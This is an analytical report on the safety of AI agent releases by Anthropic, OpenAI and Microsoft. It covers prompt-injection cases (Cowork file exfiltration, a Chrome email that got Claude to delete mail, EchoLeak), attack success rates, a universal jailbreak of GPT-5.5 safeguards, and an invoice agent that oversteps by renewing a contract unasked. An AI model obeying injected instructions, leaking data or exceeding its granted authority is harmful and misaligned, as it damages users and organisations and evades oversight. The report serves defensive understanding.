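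Such a limit still has to be precise, as a leak from Cowork showed. Cowork could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own API, which it needs to work. An outside report described how a malicious file in the shared folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list. In response, Anthropic added a check inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that session's own credential.

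Anthropic argues that defences in the model couldn't have helped in either case. This is convincing for the phishing email but less so for the malicious file, since injection training and classifiers are meant to stop hidden instructions in files and might have worked here. The new check blocks uploads with an attacker's key even when those defences fail.

### The Claude for Chrome pilot

On August 26, 2025, Anthropic released a Chrome extension to only 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan. The extension let Claude read pages, click and fill in forms using the user's existing logins. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reported results from 123 prompt injection tests covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In one successful early attack, an email posing as a message from the user's employer got Claude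 to delete the user's emails without asking.

These rates apply when an attacker has already planted instructions where the agent will read them, so they don't measure the risk of everyday use. Anthropic also ran the tests in an autonomous mode that skips most confirmations. By default, users in the pilot chose which sites Claude could access, and Claude asked before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked financial, adult and piracy sites.

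Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that end users could make good decisions about such risks. Joshi (2025), in *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers*, had objected similarly to Anthropic's earlier computer use figures, which showed more than one attack in ten succeeding. Joshi also questioned how reliable confirmations are, citing a report that OpenAI's Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $31 when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest.

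Anthropic agreed that the extension wasn't ready for the public. It wanted a small pilot because internal tests couldn't reproduce the range of websites, user requests and attacks found in real use. It planned to use the results to improve its classifiers, models and permission controls. It asked for testers whose work wasn't safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. A small pilot limits how many people an attack can hurt, although each participant faces the same risk from a given attack. It probably also attracts fewer attackers than a popular product would, so a pilot with few incidents is weak evidence that a wide release will be safe.

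Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* show that the pilot expanded quickly, to 10,000 Max subscribers on September 16 and the rest of the waitlist on September 29. All Max subscribers got access on November 24, and all paid plans on December 18. The November release also let users approve a plan once and leave Claude to carry it out without further questions, so the growing number of users could supervise the extension less closely.

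OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a complete browser with a built-in agent, to Mac users worldwide on October 21, 2025, including those on the free plan, according to its launch announcement. Plus, Pro and Business subscribers got a preview of the agent the same day. The agent couldn't run code in the browser, download files or install extensions, and it paused on sensitive sites such as banks to make sure the user was watching. OpenAI mainly restricted what the agent could do, whereas Anthropic also restricted how many people had it. OpenAI's months of experience with Operator applied only partly to Atlas, because Atlas runs on the user's own computer.

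### Prompt injection results up to late 2026

Anthropic's published rates for its browser agent fell quickly, but it changed the test along the way.

| Published | Attacks | Model and safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Pilot version with new safeguards | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker with 100 tries per environment | Claude Opus 4.5, improved safeguards | 1.4% |
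| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 probes | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | Same as above | Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, current safeguards | 0% |
| August 2026 | Same as above | Claude Fable 5, current safeguards | 0.3% |

In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that even a 1% attack success rate "represents meaningful risk". Later results support that caution. Nine months later, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported that Opus 4.5, with the strongest safeguards available in November, failed against 16.7% of a harder set of attacks. The testers had found better attacks; the product hadn't become worse. The 0% for current models could also be temporary. Still, the improvement is real, because the newer models faced the same harder attacks. Without extra safeguards, Opus 5 gave in to 3.8% of them, compared with 17.6% for Opus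 4.5.

A single attack success rate for a model is a poor guide to the risk of a particular product, because results also depend on where the agent works and how often an attacker can try. VentureBeat reported that, in February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the agent operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

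Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare coding agents as of July 2026. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With permission checks switched off, attacks on Claude models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. The testers used their own browser connection instead of either company's extension, and OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

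Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that automatic review was better than constant prompts but wanted more independent confirmation. He described a software package whose instructions direct the agent to fetch files with a second package before running the tests. The second package secretly steals data. Each step looks like normal programming, and he couldn't see how auto mode would stop the attack. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

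Claude in Chrome left beta in August 2026 and is now available on every paid plan. By default, a classifier approves routine actions. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, Claude still asks the user before certain costly or irreversible steps, such as making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic also advises people to start with sites they trust.

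## Why do companies release an agent in their own app before opening the API?

Anthropic released computer use to developers first, but OpenAI has more often started with its own products. Operator reached ChatGPT subscribers before API developers, as did several later releases. OpenAI has usually given safety as the reason. But giving its own app a head start also helps its business, so this explanation needs to be checked against the release dates and the safeguards OpenAI had at the time.

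The launch dates in the table come from OpenAI's announcements, and the API dates come from its changelog. The table also uses the rating "High" from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's scheme for grading dangerous capabilities. According to Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, OpenAI doesn't release a model it rates "High" for a risk until it has safeguards against that risk.

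| Release | First surface | API | Wait | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | ChatGPT, February 2, 2025 | June 24, 2025 | 142 days | None, after a correction |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Codex, December 18, 2025 | January 14, 2026 | 27 days | It was working on enabling API access safely |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex, February 5, 2026 | February 24, 2026 | 19 days | The same; this was the first model rated High for cybersecurity |
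| GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT and API, March 5, 2026 | March 5, 2026 | None | – |
| GPT-5.5 | ChatGPT and Codex, April 23, 2026 | April 24, 2026 | 1 day | The API needed different safeguards |

The API date for deep research may be two days early, because the model names end with the date June 26. GPT-5.4 was an exception to the pattern, as Fortune (2026) reported that it went to paying ChatGPT subscribers and the API on the same day, even though it had the same High rating as GPT-5.3-Codex. In September 2026, OpenAI partly reversed the order for GPT-6.1 Sol. It opened the API to everyone at once but, according to its release notes, started the ChatGPT and Codex rollout with Pro subscribers.

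### Deep research and the corrected sentence

Deep research is an agent that searches the web over many steps and writes a report on what it finds. OpenAI announced it in *Introducing deep research* and offered it first to Pro subscribers. *We're in Deep Research*, a commentary on the launch, included a complaint that OpenAI had published no system card and no discussion of red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. OpenAI published the system card on February 25, the day it extended the agent to its $20 plan.

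An early version of that card seemed to suggest that OpenAI was holding back the API because someone might use it for mass propaganda. OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering how it assessed persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs or get them to act. It added that in the meantime "we are only deploying this model in ChatGPT, and not the API", according to All Global News' *Why OpenAI Isn't Releasing Deep Research via API*.

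OpenAI then withdrew the explanation, saying it had worded the paper incorrectly and that its persuasion research had nothing to do with the decision about the API. The statement appears in a correction that TechCrunch added to its story, carried by the news aggregator Ben's Bites. The corrected version of OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) still describes the rethink on persuasion but doesn't mention the API.

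The test results are consistent with the correction. OpenAI rated deep research Medium for persuasion, and its rules at the time allowed the release of models at that level. Human graders rated the agent's arguments as more persuasive than roughly 80 to 90% of arguments written by people, but OpenAI's other recent models did about as well. In a game where one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword, deep research won 24% of the time and the smaller o3-mini won 62%.

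However, the choice of surface still matters under the corrected card. OpenAI argues there that deep research is a poor tool for mass persuasion because it is slow, needs a lot of computing power and has low rate limits. OpenAI sets those limits and could keep them low in ChatGPT, whereas an API is meant to let customers build on the model and buy more of it. So the risk assessment depended partly on how OpenAI was selling the agent, even if persuasion had no influence on the API date. The correction also left the 142-day wait without any official explanation.

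### What an API gives up

Suppose someone wants to find security holes in the websites of 5,000 companies. In a consumer app, they would have to work within one account's usage limits, but with an API they can write a program that sends requests all night, starting a new one whenever another finishes. Goldman reported that OpenAI held back full API access to GPT-5.3-Codex because it would let people automate the model at scale. Large volumes are normal on an API, and OpenAI encourages them by charging half price for work that can wait, which benefits criminals scanning servers as well as companies sorting invoices.

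The difference between a company's own app and an API is one of degree, because users can automate some apps too. OpenAI made GPT-5.3-Codex available in the command-line version of Codex on the day of its release, and a short script can run a command-line program repeatedly. Subscription limits restrict how much the script can use the agent, but they don't require a person to be present.

An API also lets the builder write the agent's standing instructions. A security firm might truthfully write that its users have permission to attack the systems they are testing, but a criminal can write the same sentence, and the model cannot check whether it is true. Builders can also make the agent more or less cautious in some ways. For example, OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 a default policy on when to ask for confirmation while operating a computer, but API developers can customise it.

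Finally, the model company may not know who is using the agent. If a developer has 1,000 users and one of them is writing malware, OpenAI sees a single customer whose traffic is mostly harmless. Cutting off the developer would stop the attacker but also disconnect the other 999 users.

A company can also respond more flexibly inside its own product. When OpenAI's systems detected a risky request to GPT-5.3-Codex, they could pass it to the less capable GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex*, 2026). On the API, a customer who exceeds the threshold for suspicious activity gets an error instead (OpenAI, *Cybersecurity checks*). Customers choose a particular model and test their software with it, so silently switching models would probably cause them more trouble than an error.

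### The safeguards on GPT-5.5's API

OpenAI updated its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on the day the API opened to describe the API's safeguards. The main one is a pair of classifiers. The first is fast and only checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the response against a list of threats and blocks it if it belongs to a high-risk category. The second model would allow an answer about configuring a firewall but block instructions for chaining several flaws into a working attack, unless the user had joined Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for vetted security workers.

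OpenAI had already built this system for GPT-5.3-Codex, and it covers more than the API. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes automated checks in ChatGPT, Codex and the API. Builders can't opt out of these checks.

OpenAI may also examine an account more closely, sometimes using a human reviewer, when it reaches a certain level of cyber risk. It can then add monitoring, block more of the account's requests, restrict its access to advanced cyber capabilities, or ban it. The thresholds and responses vary by surface. The system card doesn't give the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI treats an API customer more strictly than a ChatGPT subscriber with the same behaviour.

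OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide describes a slower process for cutting off whole organisations. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-5 and currently applies it mainly to biology and chemistry. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. The delay gives an honest builder time to find the user responsible, but it also lets a dishonest builder keep using the model until the deadline.

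The safety identifier is meant to help OpenAI act against one person instead. It is a code, different for each end user, that the builder attaches to each request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises builders to create the code by hashing a username or email address into a string that OpenAI can't easily read. OpenAI can then see, for example, that the same person sent 40 suspicious requests without learning who that person is. For visitors who haven't logged in, the builder can send a code for the session.

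Identifiers are optional, but OpenAI recommends them for products with individual users. Builders have a strong reason to include them, because OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation if suspicious cyber activity passes the threshold and there are no identifiers. If there are, it can cut off only the user involved, after warnings and a human review.

Blocking users by code works well for an honest builder with a few bad users, but it has gaps. A blocked user can open a new account with the builder and get a new code, so OpenAI asks builders to prevent this. Someone who spreads their work across several builders may look like several unrelated people. A criminal who is also the builder can make up as many users as they like, so OpenAI has to recognise the pattern across the whole account. OpenAI also can't reverse a mistaken block, because it states in its biology and chemistry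 guidance that it can't currently unblock an individual identifier.

OpenAI makes separate arrangements with customers that do a lot of security work or offer coding tools. Some keep content that the classifiers have flagged as a severe cyber risk, so that OpenAI's staff can investigate it. Others only share information about threats, which may not include the suspicious conversations themselves. OpenAI kept its existing arrangements for most customers.

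| Safeguard | Who operates it | Can a builder do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage cyber classifier | OpenAI | No, though vetted users face fewer blocks |
| Action against risky accounts | OpenAI | No |
| Safety identifier | Builder | Yes, at the risk of losing access for everyone |
| Keeping flagged content or sharing threat information | OpenAI with selected customers | Most customers have no such arrangement |
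| Confirmation policy for computer use | OpenAI supplies a default | Builder can customise it |
| User log-in, content filters and human review | Builder | Yes; OpenAI only recommends them |

The required safeguards screen for dangerous requests, while most of the optional ones concern who is making the request and whether anyone checks the agent's work. An agent that deletes the wrong customer records may never send a request that a cyber classifier would flag.

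### Do the delays match the danger?

OpenAI's release history only partly supports the idea that it delays the API for safety. If safety is the reason, the longest delays should be for the models that add the most danger or need new safeguards.

*Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) described the model as stronger at cybersecurity than any OpenAI had released before. But the ordinary GPT-5.2 had been on the API since December 11, a week before the Codex version launched. In a comparison OpenAI published in February, GPT-5.2 scored 67.7% on a set of hacking challenges and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 67.4%. Their scores on two coding tests were also within two percentage points of each other. On these measures, OpenAI withheld very little that API users didn't already have by making them wait 27 days for GPT-5.2-Codex.

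The safety reason could still be sincere. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of a High rating but said it was planning for more capable models, so the release may have been practice for those. The 27-day wait also included the Christmas holidays, which may explain part of it.

The case is stronger for GPT-5.3-Codex. It scored 77.6% on the same hacking challenges, and OpenAI had trained it specifically to find software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, but took a precautionary approach. It was also the first model to need the safeguards that come with a High rating, so the API version could plausibly have taken another 19 days.

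GPT-5.4's simultaneous release in ChatGPT and the API supports this reading. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), its cyber safeguards built on those OpenAI already had in place for GPT-5.3-Codex in ChatGPT and the API. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* adds that these safeguards included blocking individual high-risk requests from customers with zero data retention. A High rating evidently doesn't require OpenAI to launch in its own app first. Once the API safeguards existed, OpenAI could release a model with the same rating in both places at once.

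### What could OpenAI do in one day?

GPT-5.5 was a further step up in cyber capability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had it attempt a simulated attack on a company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex never did. The simulation had no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

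OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 23, 2026) that the API needed different safeguards and that it was working on the requirements with partners and customers. It opened the API the next day. One day is enough to finish an agreement, change a setting or see whether the classifiers are blocking too many ordinary programmers. The delay also lets engineers add one large group of users at a time. But a day is far too short to learn much about misuse, since some attackers would barely have started and investigators would have had little time to notice the others.

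OpenAI could not have built the API safeguards between GPT-5.5's launch on April 23 and its API release. The classifiers dated from GPT-5.3-Codex, although OpenAI had made them stricter, and nearly 200 partners had tried GPT-5.5 before launch. Most of the preparation must have come before April 23. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how much work the API safeguards took, and a same-day release might have been about as safe.

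It is less clear whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that they were. Outside testers hired to get past them found weaknesses, and OpenAI reported that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified from those tests. But the UK institute found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got harmful answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It took experts six hours to develop. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI sent had a configuration problem.

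That uncertainty affected ChatGPT and Codex users on April 23 as much as API customers on April 24. Waiting a week or two might have given the institute time to test a corrected version, but OpenAI chose to launch in its own apps and the API without that result.

OpenAI was also still developing parts of the system when it opened the API. It warned that some users might find the stricter classifiers annoying until it had tuned them, and said it would keep improving its arrangements with security customers. On June 23, two months after the API opened, builders got a dashboard showing which safety identifiers had had requests blocked.

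### Computing capacity, price and competition

Computing capacity is the best commercial explanation for why OpenAI released deep research in its app first. According to Willison (2025), the $20 plan included 10 queries a month and the $200 plan included 120, so a subscriber who used them all paid $2 or less per query. When the API opened, OpenAI charged by the token, a short piece of text. OpenAI's *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3* lists the larger model at $10 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. A programmer who replied to the post had used about a million of each per question, which would cost about $50 at those prices.

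This programmer was testing mathematical or scientific conjectures, so the queries were probably unusually heavy, and the price of a query isn't the same as the cost of running it. Still, deep research could clearly use a lot of computing power. Fixed monthly allowances let OpenAI predict demand, whereas a few API customers could have caused a sudden surge. OpenAI could have set low limits on the API too, but programmers can't build much of a product on a service that cuts them off after 120 queries.

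Capacity explains the later releases less well. OpenAI added GPT-5.5 Pro to the API on the same day as the standard version, even though Pro uses more computing power per answer and costs six times as much per token. GPT-5.4 Pro also reached the API together with the cheaper GPT-5.4. If capacity were the main constraint, OpenAI would probably have held back its most expensive models longest.

Price seems even less likely to have caused a delay. OpenAI had already published GPT-5.5's API prices when it told programmers to wait. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.2 Codex to developers through the Responses API*, OpenAI did charge 40% more for GPT-5.2-Codex than for earlier GPT-5 Codex models, but deciding on a higher price doesn't take 27 days.

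OpenAI's incentive to attract people to Codex is harder to dismiss. Cursor, a competing coding tool, also offers OpenAI's models. Unless OpenAI made a separate arrangement with them, competitors like Cursor couldn't offer GPT-5.3-Codex for 19 days. Programmers who wanted the newest model had to use OpenAI's product, and some would have stayed. OpenAI benefits from such a delay whether or not it planned to, but it has never given this as a reason, and the dates can't prove that it was one.

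OpenAI also had an engineering reason to launch GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex, its own coding agent, because it had tuned the model for that agent's tools and working methods. The model could run in the setting its developers knew best before thousands of builders connected it to their own software. An early release in Codex would therefore make sense even for a model with no unusual cyber skills.

Safety probably explains much of the delay for GPT-5.3-Codex, while limited computing capacity probably explains much of the delay for deep research. GPT-5.2-Codex is the least clear case, because the safety benefit was small and Codex gained nearly four weeks of exclusivity. Public evidence of what OpenAI did during each delay would reveal more about its reasons than its general statements about safety do. The changelog entries for the API releases of GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex don't describe any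 new safeguards.

Delaying an API release also achieves less when competitors sell a similar agent. While OpenAI was keeping deep research off its API, the search company Perplexity began selling programmers its own version, based on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to All Global News. People could therefore automate research, for good or bad purposes, without waiting for OpenAI.

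### When other people build the consumer app

Once an API is open, anyone can build a consumer agent with it, so the model company no longer decides whether the public gets one. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became popular in early 2026, is an extreme example because it doesn't need a business to run it. People install it on their own computers and can connect it to a model with their own API key. To the model company this looks like developer access, but the user may have no more technical knowledge than a ChatGPT subscriber.

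This makes enforcement easier in one respect, because the person who holds the API key is also the end user. A company that finds misuse can cut off the right person without a safety identifier. But OpenAI advises builders to test their product against hostile inputs, have people review important outputs and give users a way to report problems to a human, which assumes that someone is responsible for the finished product. Volunteers can add sensible defaults to an open-source agent, but users can change the code or settings, and nobody between the model company and the user has to keep the protections on.

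The model company can still build more checks into the API. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in its API on September 3, 2026, it introduced monitoring that looks for signs of misaligned behaviour and can stop a conversation for review. The monitoring runs on supported requests to OpenAI's Responses API, which developers must use if they want the model to call tools, so it should cover many independently built agents. However, it runs while the agent works, so an agent may complete a harmful action before the monitoring catches it.

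An agent that runs all day can use far more computing power than a flat monthly subscription fee covers, so a model company has a financial reason to stop people from using a subscription log-in with outside software. The company also has to control which software can use those log-ins if it wants an app-first release to keep a new model inside its own app. Codex subscribers have received new models before people with API keys, so an outside agent that could use a subscriber's log-in might get a new model before the API opened.

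From October 28, 2026, OpenAI let eligible Pro and Business subscribers claim up to $500 a month in API credits by linking an API organisation they own. They can spend the credits on software OpenAI didn't build, while OpenAI meters the use and applies its API safeguards. The subscriber then takes on the developer's job of choosing the agent's tools and deciding which actions need approval.

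## What does an enterprise release hand over to the customer?

In an enterprise product, the employer makes most of the decisions that an individual would make when running an agent with their own API key. Employees sign in through the company's single sign-on, so closing a departing employee's account also ends their access to the agent. Administrators decide which tools and websites the agent can use and how much a team can spend on it. The company can also collect logs, which its security team can use to investigate problems.

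The vendor supplies these controls, but the customer has to set up many of them. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide* starts with a technical phase in which the customer configures who can delegate work to Claude, which services Claude can connect to and how the customer will monitor it.

### An invoice agent that tries to renew a contract

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders, gives the example of an agent that processes a firm's invoices. The agent notices that the firm's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

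An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and refer it to someone else. Conventional software would stop because a renewal falls outside its rules. An agent can adapt when information is missing, which helps with untidy invoices but also lets it conclude that the renewal is part of its job.

OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for anything beyond it. For example, the firm's payment system could accept the agent's payments only if they match an existing purchase order, and send all others to a manager. Routine invoices would still go through, but the renewal would need the manager's approval.

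| Control | Effect on the renewal | Who configures it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to sign contracts | Makes the attempt less likely | Customer |
| Approved suppliers and a payment limit | None, if the renewal is within both | Customer |
| Purchase-order rule with a manager's approval | Holds the payment | Customer, in its payment system |
| Temporary credential that covers only approved invoices | Payment system rejects the renewal | Customer sets the scope; the payment system must enforce it |
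| Activity log | Doesn't stop it, but helps investigators trace it | Vendor supplies the records; customer collects them |

The request to the manager, like a permission prompt, has to make clear what the action will do. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the name of the service, the proposed effect and where it will happen.

This division of work applies even when the vendor runs the agent. According to OpenAI, the vendor then usually secures the service and keeps customers separate from one another. The customer still decides who can use the agent, which data and applications it can access and when it needs approval. The renewal could therefore still go through even if the vendor did its part perfectly.

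### Reach and blast radius

An agent's reach covers the data it can read, the actions it can take and the places it can send information. Its blast radius is the harm that is still possible with the controls in place. The purchase-order rule reduces the invoice agent's blast radius but not its reach, since the agent can still contact the payment system.

A control can reduce one kind of harm without reducing another. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. If a person has to approve each reply, the agent can't send a bad one by itself. But it has already read the sensitive records and could still disclose them through another route, such as a web request. The enterprise customer therefore has to limit which records the agent can read and which outside addresses it can contact, too.

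An agent's reach can also grow without anyone at the company deciding to expand it. An update may give a read-only connector the ability to change data. OpenAI recommends blocking such new abilities until the person responsible for the connector has reviewed them.

Workplace agents can have very broad access because they are most useful when connected to shared files, email and internal systems. In a simulation by Cyberhaven, a data security company, agents that could publish information externally disclosed confidential material in 87 of 100 business tasks, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026). Cyberhaven sells products that address this problem, and a simulation can't establish how often it happens in real companies. Still, the result suggests that customers shouldn't rely on an agent to identify confidential material if it can also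 publish externally.

### EchoLeak and later flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on an employee's work emails, chats and files. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw they called EchoLeak. An attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee and wait for the employee to ask Copilot a work question. Copilot might then retrieve the email along with internal data, follow the instructions and send some of the data to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Copilot's default settings caused the exposure.

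INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft said that no customers were affected and that it had no evidence anyone had exploited the flaw. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) also reports that researchers found the flaw privately and Microsoft fixed it before the public announcement.

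EchoLeak shows a benefit and a risk of hosted enterprise products. Microsoft protected every customer with one repair, including those without a security team. But until then, the flaw potentially exposed many organisations at once, and it got past several of Microsoft's defences, including a filter for prompt injection.

Researchers keep finding similar problems. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported a flaw that could have let an attacker steal data after one click. In December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three more attacks that needed no click. According to *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), Microsoft had fixed all three between September 17 and November 15, and the researchers knew of no real-world use of them.

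AIAIAI.FYI also noted that a documented block on outbound traffic from Copilot's sandbox had failed. A customer who relied on that block would have underestimated how much damage Copilot could do. OpenAI's guide recommends testing whether controls work under realistic attacks, but customers may not be able to inspect everything the vendor runs.

### How a consumer agent exposed Vercel

In 2026 an attacker got into Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, through an agent product that Vercel had never bought. The product, Context's AI Office Suite, was a consumer service with agents that could build documents and act in a user's other applications. According to Context's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee appears to have signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

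A permission like this gives the service an OAuth token, a digital key that lets it into the account without the user's password. In March, Context discovered that an attacker had broken into its cloud systems. It later concluded that the attacker had probably taken some users' tokens and apparently used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, which holds a company's email and documents. Trend Micro, a security company, reports that the attacker then moved into Vercel's internal systems and began listing customers' environment variables, settings that can include passwords and keys.

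The damage came from the broad permission the employee had given the agent, and Context's statement doesn't suggest that the agent itself misbehaved. Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant that permission for the company's workspace, so a stricter rule about outside applications could have blocked this route into the company. This is Context's account, and Context has an interest in drawing attention to Vercel's settings and not only to its own security failure.

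Context's enterprise product ran separately in customers' own environments, and Context says the incident didn't affect it. That supports keeping an agent inside systems the customer controls, but buying such a product doesn't stop employees from using other agents. OpenAI warns that people can turn to less well-governed tools when controls make legitimate work difficult. An employer therefore has to control both the agents it has approved and which outside agents can connect to work accounts.

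### What administrators can change in Claude Cowork

Defaults matter because some administrators will never change them. The table gives Cowork's main defaults in late November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. Cowork and its browser are off by default for organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy rules.

| Setting | Team plan | Enterprise plan |
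|---|---|---|
| Cowork available to staff | On | On |
| Sessions on Anthropic's servers | On | Off |
| Built-in web browser | On | On |
| Staff may choose automatic approval | On | On |
| Staff may permanently approve connector tools that can change data | Off | Off |

Enterprise customers therefore get a more cautious default for where the agent runs, but not for every setting. Most new Enterprise tasks also begin with manual approval, although an employee can switch to automatic approval unless an administrator has disabled it. Administrators can give different teams different permissions, but for connector approvals the strictest rule applies, so a role can't loosen the organisation's setting.

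Administrators can also restrict individual actions within a connector, according to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*. If the firm's finance connector treats reading invoices and making payments as separate actions, an administrator could allow only the first. Cowork could then check invoices but could not renew the subscription through that connector.

If the firm does want the agent to make payments, it still needs a rule in its payment system, because Cowork's approval setting relies on the employee using the agent. In OpenAI's example, the decision must be independent. The employee may want the renewal too, or may not realise that it creates a contract.

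Some controls also cover less than their names suggest. Cowork follows the organisation's network rules, but Anthropic states that these don't apply to connectors (including Claude in Chrome), web search or the tool that fetches web pages. An administrator who limits network access to a few addresses could therefore believe the agent is more confined than it is. Web search and Claude in Chrome have separate switches. Changes to the network rules don't affect sessions already running.

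Administrators control browsing with a different list of permitted and forbidden sites. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*, this list covers both the Chrome extension and Cowork's built-in browser. On company-managed computers, administrators can also restrict which folders employees share with Cowork.

Anthropic's guides don't report how many customers change these settings. OpenAI's guide recommends that each company keep an inventory of its agents that names each agent's owner and records what the agent can reach. Without this inventory, a company may not know which settings to check.

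### What the customer's security team can see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on staff computers to watch for suspicious programs and file changes. The virtual machine that isolated Cowork's code also blocked this software, so security teams could see that a virtual machine was running but not what was happening inside it. In May 2026 Anthropic said that administrators could retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledged that this was "not the same as live monitoring".

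Other records were also missing at first. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* stated that audit logs, data exports and the Compliance API didn't include Cowork activity. Customers use the Compliance API to retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. Anthropic has since extended it to Cowork and also lets customers put their EDR software inside the virtual machine.

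| Source of information | What it records | How the customer gets it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event stream | Tool calls, connected folders, approval decisions and errors | Live, through the customer's monitoring system | Administrator must set it up; most content is off by default |
| Compliance API | Prompts, responses and tool activity | Customer retrieves it afterwards | Enterprise plans only; local sessions go back at most 30 days |
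| EDR inside the virtual machine (beta) | Activity in the virtual machine | Through the customer's existing security software | Local sessions on Mac and Windows only |

Cowork sends the event stream while the agent works, but Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that no events leave Cowork until an administrator enters the address of a monitoring system. A company that discovers this during an investigation can't recover the events it never collected, although it may still find a transcript through the Compliance API.

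Current versions also leave out prompt text, Claude's responses and the details of tool calls unless an administrator turns them on. If the invoice agent paid for the renewal, the stream would show that a tool call had succeeded and whether the user had approved it, but not details such as the supplier or the amount. OpenAI's minimum list of things to log includes an action's destination and material effect, so Cowork's default stream doesn't meet that minimum.

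The default makes sense because full logs can contain confidential documents and employees' private information. OpenAI also advises customers to minimise or redact sensitive content. A firm using the invoice agent could get the missing details from its payment system and match them to Cowork's events by time and user. It would have to do something like this for sessions started on the web or a phone, because Cowork's stream never includes their content.

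The Compliance API provides the fuller record. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a transcript that identifies the user and includes prompts, responses and tool activity. The 30-day limit on local sessions could still be a problem if a company learns of an attack late. Context, for example, detected its intrusion in March 2026 but did not publish what it had learned about Vercel until April 19. A customer who wants a longer history has to regularly retrieve and store the transcripts.

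The EDR option comes closest to solving the original problem, because the customer's own software monitors the virtual machine directly. But Anthropic says customers' EDR tools can't observe sessions that run on Anthropic's servers. An Enterprise customer that turns on cloud sessions, perhaps so that tasks continue after an employee closes their laptop, therefore can't monitor those sessions with EDR.

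An attack may not be obvious even in a complete log. Anthropic points out that if hidden instructions lead an agent to send data out through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

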